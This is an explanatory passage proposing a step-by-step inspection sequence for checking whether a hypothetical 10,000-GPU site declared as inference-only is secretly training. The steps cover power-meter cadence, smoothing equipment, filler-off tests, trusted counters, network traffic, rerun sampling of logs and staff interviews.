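A hypothetical site has 10,000 GPUs, each rated at 1,000 W, and its operator declares that it does only inference. The operator reports a constant power draw of 9.7 MW, counting only the GPUs for simplicity. That is 970 W per GPU, which would fit either the filled training example or very busy inference. The steps below run roughly from least to most intrusive. Published tests support parts of them, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

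#### The meter's speed

The inspector should first ask what interval the operator averaged the 9.7 MW over. Ten-minute averages, or one reading every few seconds, could not show a cadence near 1 Hz, so they would neither support nor contradict the declaration.

A meter that takes several readings a second would be more useful. If the site were running the example job with its filler, power would swing by about 0.55 MW either side of the average once a second. That swing would be good evidence that thousands of GPUs were working in step, but weaker evidence of training, because synchronised batches or the building's own equipment might also cause a rhythm. If the readings showed no rhythm, the inspector could rule out a filler as imperfect as the example's, but not a more complete fill, energy storage or a cadence outside the search band. The tracker has worked only on simulated power.

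Slower records are still useful because they show the daily pattern. If an operator declared a chat service, power that never changed between day and night would fit that declaration poorly. There could be innocent reasons, such as users in many time zones, more requests than the service could handle, or batch work that filled the quiet hours. The comparison works only if the operator has declared what kind of inference it does, not just "inference".

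#### The smoothing equipment

Next, the inspector needs a list of every filler, firmware power floor, capacitor bank and battery, and where each sits relative to the meter. The site's agreement with its grid operator can confirm why the equipment is there, but not what computation is running behind the smoothed power draw. If a large battery sits between the meter and the GPUs, the inspector should measure again on the GPU side.

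A filler at an inference site needs an explanation, since published fillers are designed for the stalls in training, but there are several innocent ones. The operator may have kept the software from a recent training run, or may want to soften the fall in power when a large batch ends. A filler could also smooth the sudden drops in a server's power that Vercellino and colleagues recorded while requests arrived at a constant rate.

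An inspector who found no batteries or capacitors for smoothing power would have some reason to think that the workload itself was steady, because such equipment is hard to hide from someone walking through the building. A filler is a program and easier to hide, so its absence from the operator's list is weak evidence that none is running.

#### A short period with the filler off

If the site uses a filler, switching it off should help distinguish training from inference. The example training job's power would start to swing between 10 MW and 3 MW once a second, and its average would drop from 9.7 to 7.9 MW. An inference service might also draw less power, but its remaining power use would follow its requests. If nothing changed, the filler had been adding very little, as expected when GPUs are already fully busy.

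The utility would have to agree before a test with the filler turned off, because the power swing could exceed the site's limits. The inspector could start with a single row of 100 GPUs and a meter on that row, where the same job's power would swing by only 70 kW. Five minutes is enough for one run of the cadence tracker. Several tests at unannounced times would be better, since an operator who knew the schedule could pause a job. The inspector would also have to disable any power floor and bypass any energy storage.

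Exposed dips could still have a legal cause, such as permitted fine-tuning. Batch turnover is a less convincing explanation for dips this deep, because Wang and colleagues found that GPUs did not return to their idle power level between batches during continuous serving. The proposal to use this test on an operator who may not cooperate needs trials.

#### Trusted counters

A filler that keeps its data in registers should produce bursts of Tensor Core work once a second with little memory traffic, a pattern that counters read every 100 milliseconds could detect. Finding this pattern across much of the site would suggest filled training, since token generation should keep memory busy throughout. Prompt processing is harder to tell from training because it also does a lot of arithmetic, and an inference site may run a filler too.

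Counters that the inspector can trust are also hard to obtain. Baker and colleagues expect the security features of current AI chips to be too weak to provide them, and a thorough fix might require replacing the chips. Until security improves, the inspector can use readings from the operator's own software to decide where to look, but not to establish whether a workload is training or inference.

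#### Network traffic

Copies of a model that serve separate users have no gradients to average, unlike the copies in a training job. The inspector could therefore count the bytes on the links between servers and check whether large parts of the site exchange data in the same bursts. With a connection of 100 GB per second, each GPU in the example could send up to 30 GB during a 300-millisecond stall. Responses to users would add up to only 20 MB per second for the whole site, assuming 10,000 responses a second, each with 500 tokens of four bytes.

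Large inference systems can also produce heavy traffic, especially if the operator processes prompts on one group of GPUs and generates tokens on another, which requires moving large amounts of stored data between the two groups. Installing a new version of a model also sends data to every server, but this doesn't happen every second.

Baker and colleagues go further and propose taps that record a random sample of the data itself. At 100 GB per second, a tap that kept everything would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. The data may be encrypted, and when they wrote in 2025, no one had solved the problem of telling from the samples whether the cluster ran only its declared program. Byte counts would be much simpler, but they can't distinguish gradients from anything else of the same size and timing.

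#### Served outputs and a rerun sample

Finally, the inspector can check the inference itself. The operator would log prompts, responses and model versions, and the inspector would rerun a random sample of entries on a computer that both sides trust. If 1% of the entries were false and every false one failed the rerun, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

A rerun can also fail to match the original output when the operator is honest. Models often choose tokens partly at random, and rounding errors depend on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In some models, the other requests in a batch also affect which parts of the model handle a prompt. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random seeds, rerunning whole batches and using integer arithmetic, all of which the operator would have to arrange in advance. They estimate that storing the data would add about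 0.01% to the cost of inference. Protecting users' privacy would be harder, and might require the inspector to run the checks on a secured computer at the site.

A perfect match would show that the declared model produced the sampled responses, but training could still run on the remaining GPUs. To establish that inference used the whole site, the inspector has to compare the total work in the log with the site's capacity.

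Suppose the log contains a billion requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens, for a model with 70 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, that is 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day. If the site has 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, its maximum is 8.6 × 10²³ operations a day. GPUs never reach that maximum in practice. If the service achieved 40% of it while running, the logged requests would account for about 40% of the site's time. If it achieved only 16%, they would account for all of it.

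The result thus depends heavily on the service's efficiency, for which Baker and colleagues cite figures from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload. The inspector could narrow the range by timing sample requests on the same type of hardware at the same batch sizes. The inspector would also need to check the log for repeated requests, which would inflate the total. An inefficient but honest service could still leave a gap. GPUs held in reserve could also explain missing responses, but they would not draw 970 W each unless they were running a filler.

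#### When the results remain ambiguous

The combination of results matters more than any single one. Flat power and a complete log that the inspector can reproduce would support the declaration. A log that covered only half of the site's capacity and bursts of traffic across the site every second would justify closer investigation, even if the power were flat.

For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification and then concentrating on the suspicious machines or staff. Interviews could help because a large training run involves many people. Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529 contributors, 222 of them core. A state determined to hide a run might use a smaller and more loyal group, so a lack of reports from staff would not show that no hidden run took place. If doubts persisted, the two sides could agree to let inspectors examine code directly. In extreme cases,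 the inspector could demand that the operator switch the cluster off during the investigation. This would stop a hidden training run, but if the cluster were running a legitimate service, it would cut off every user.
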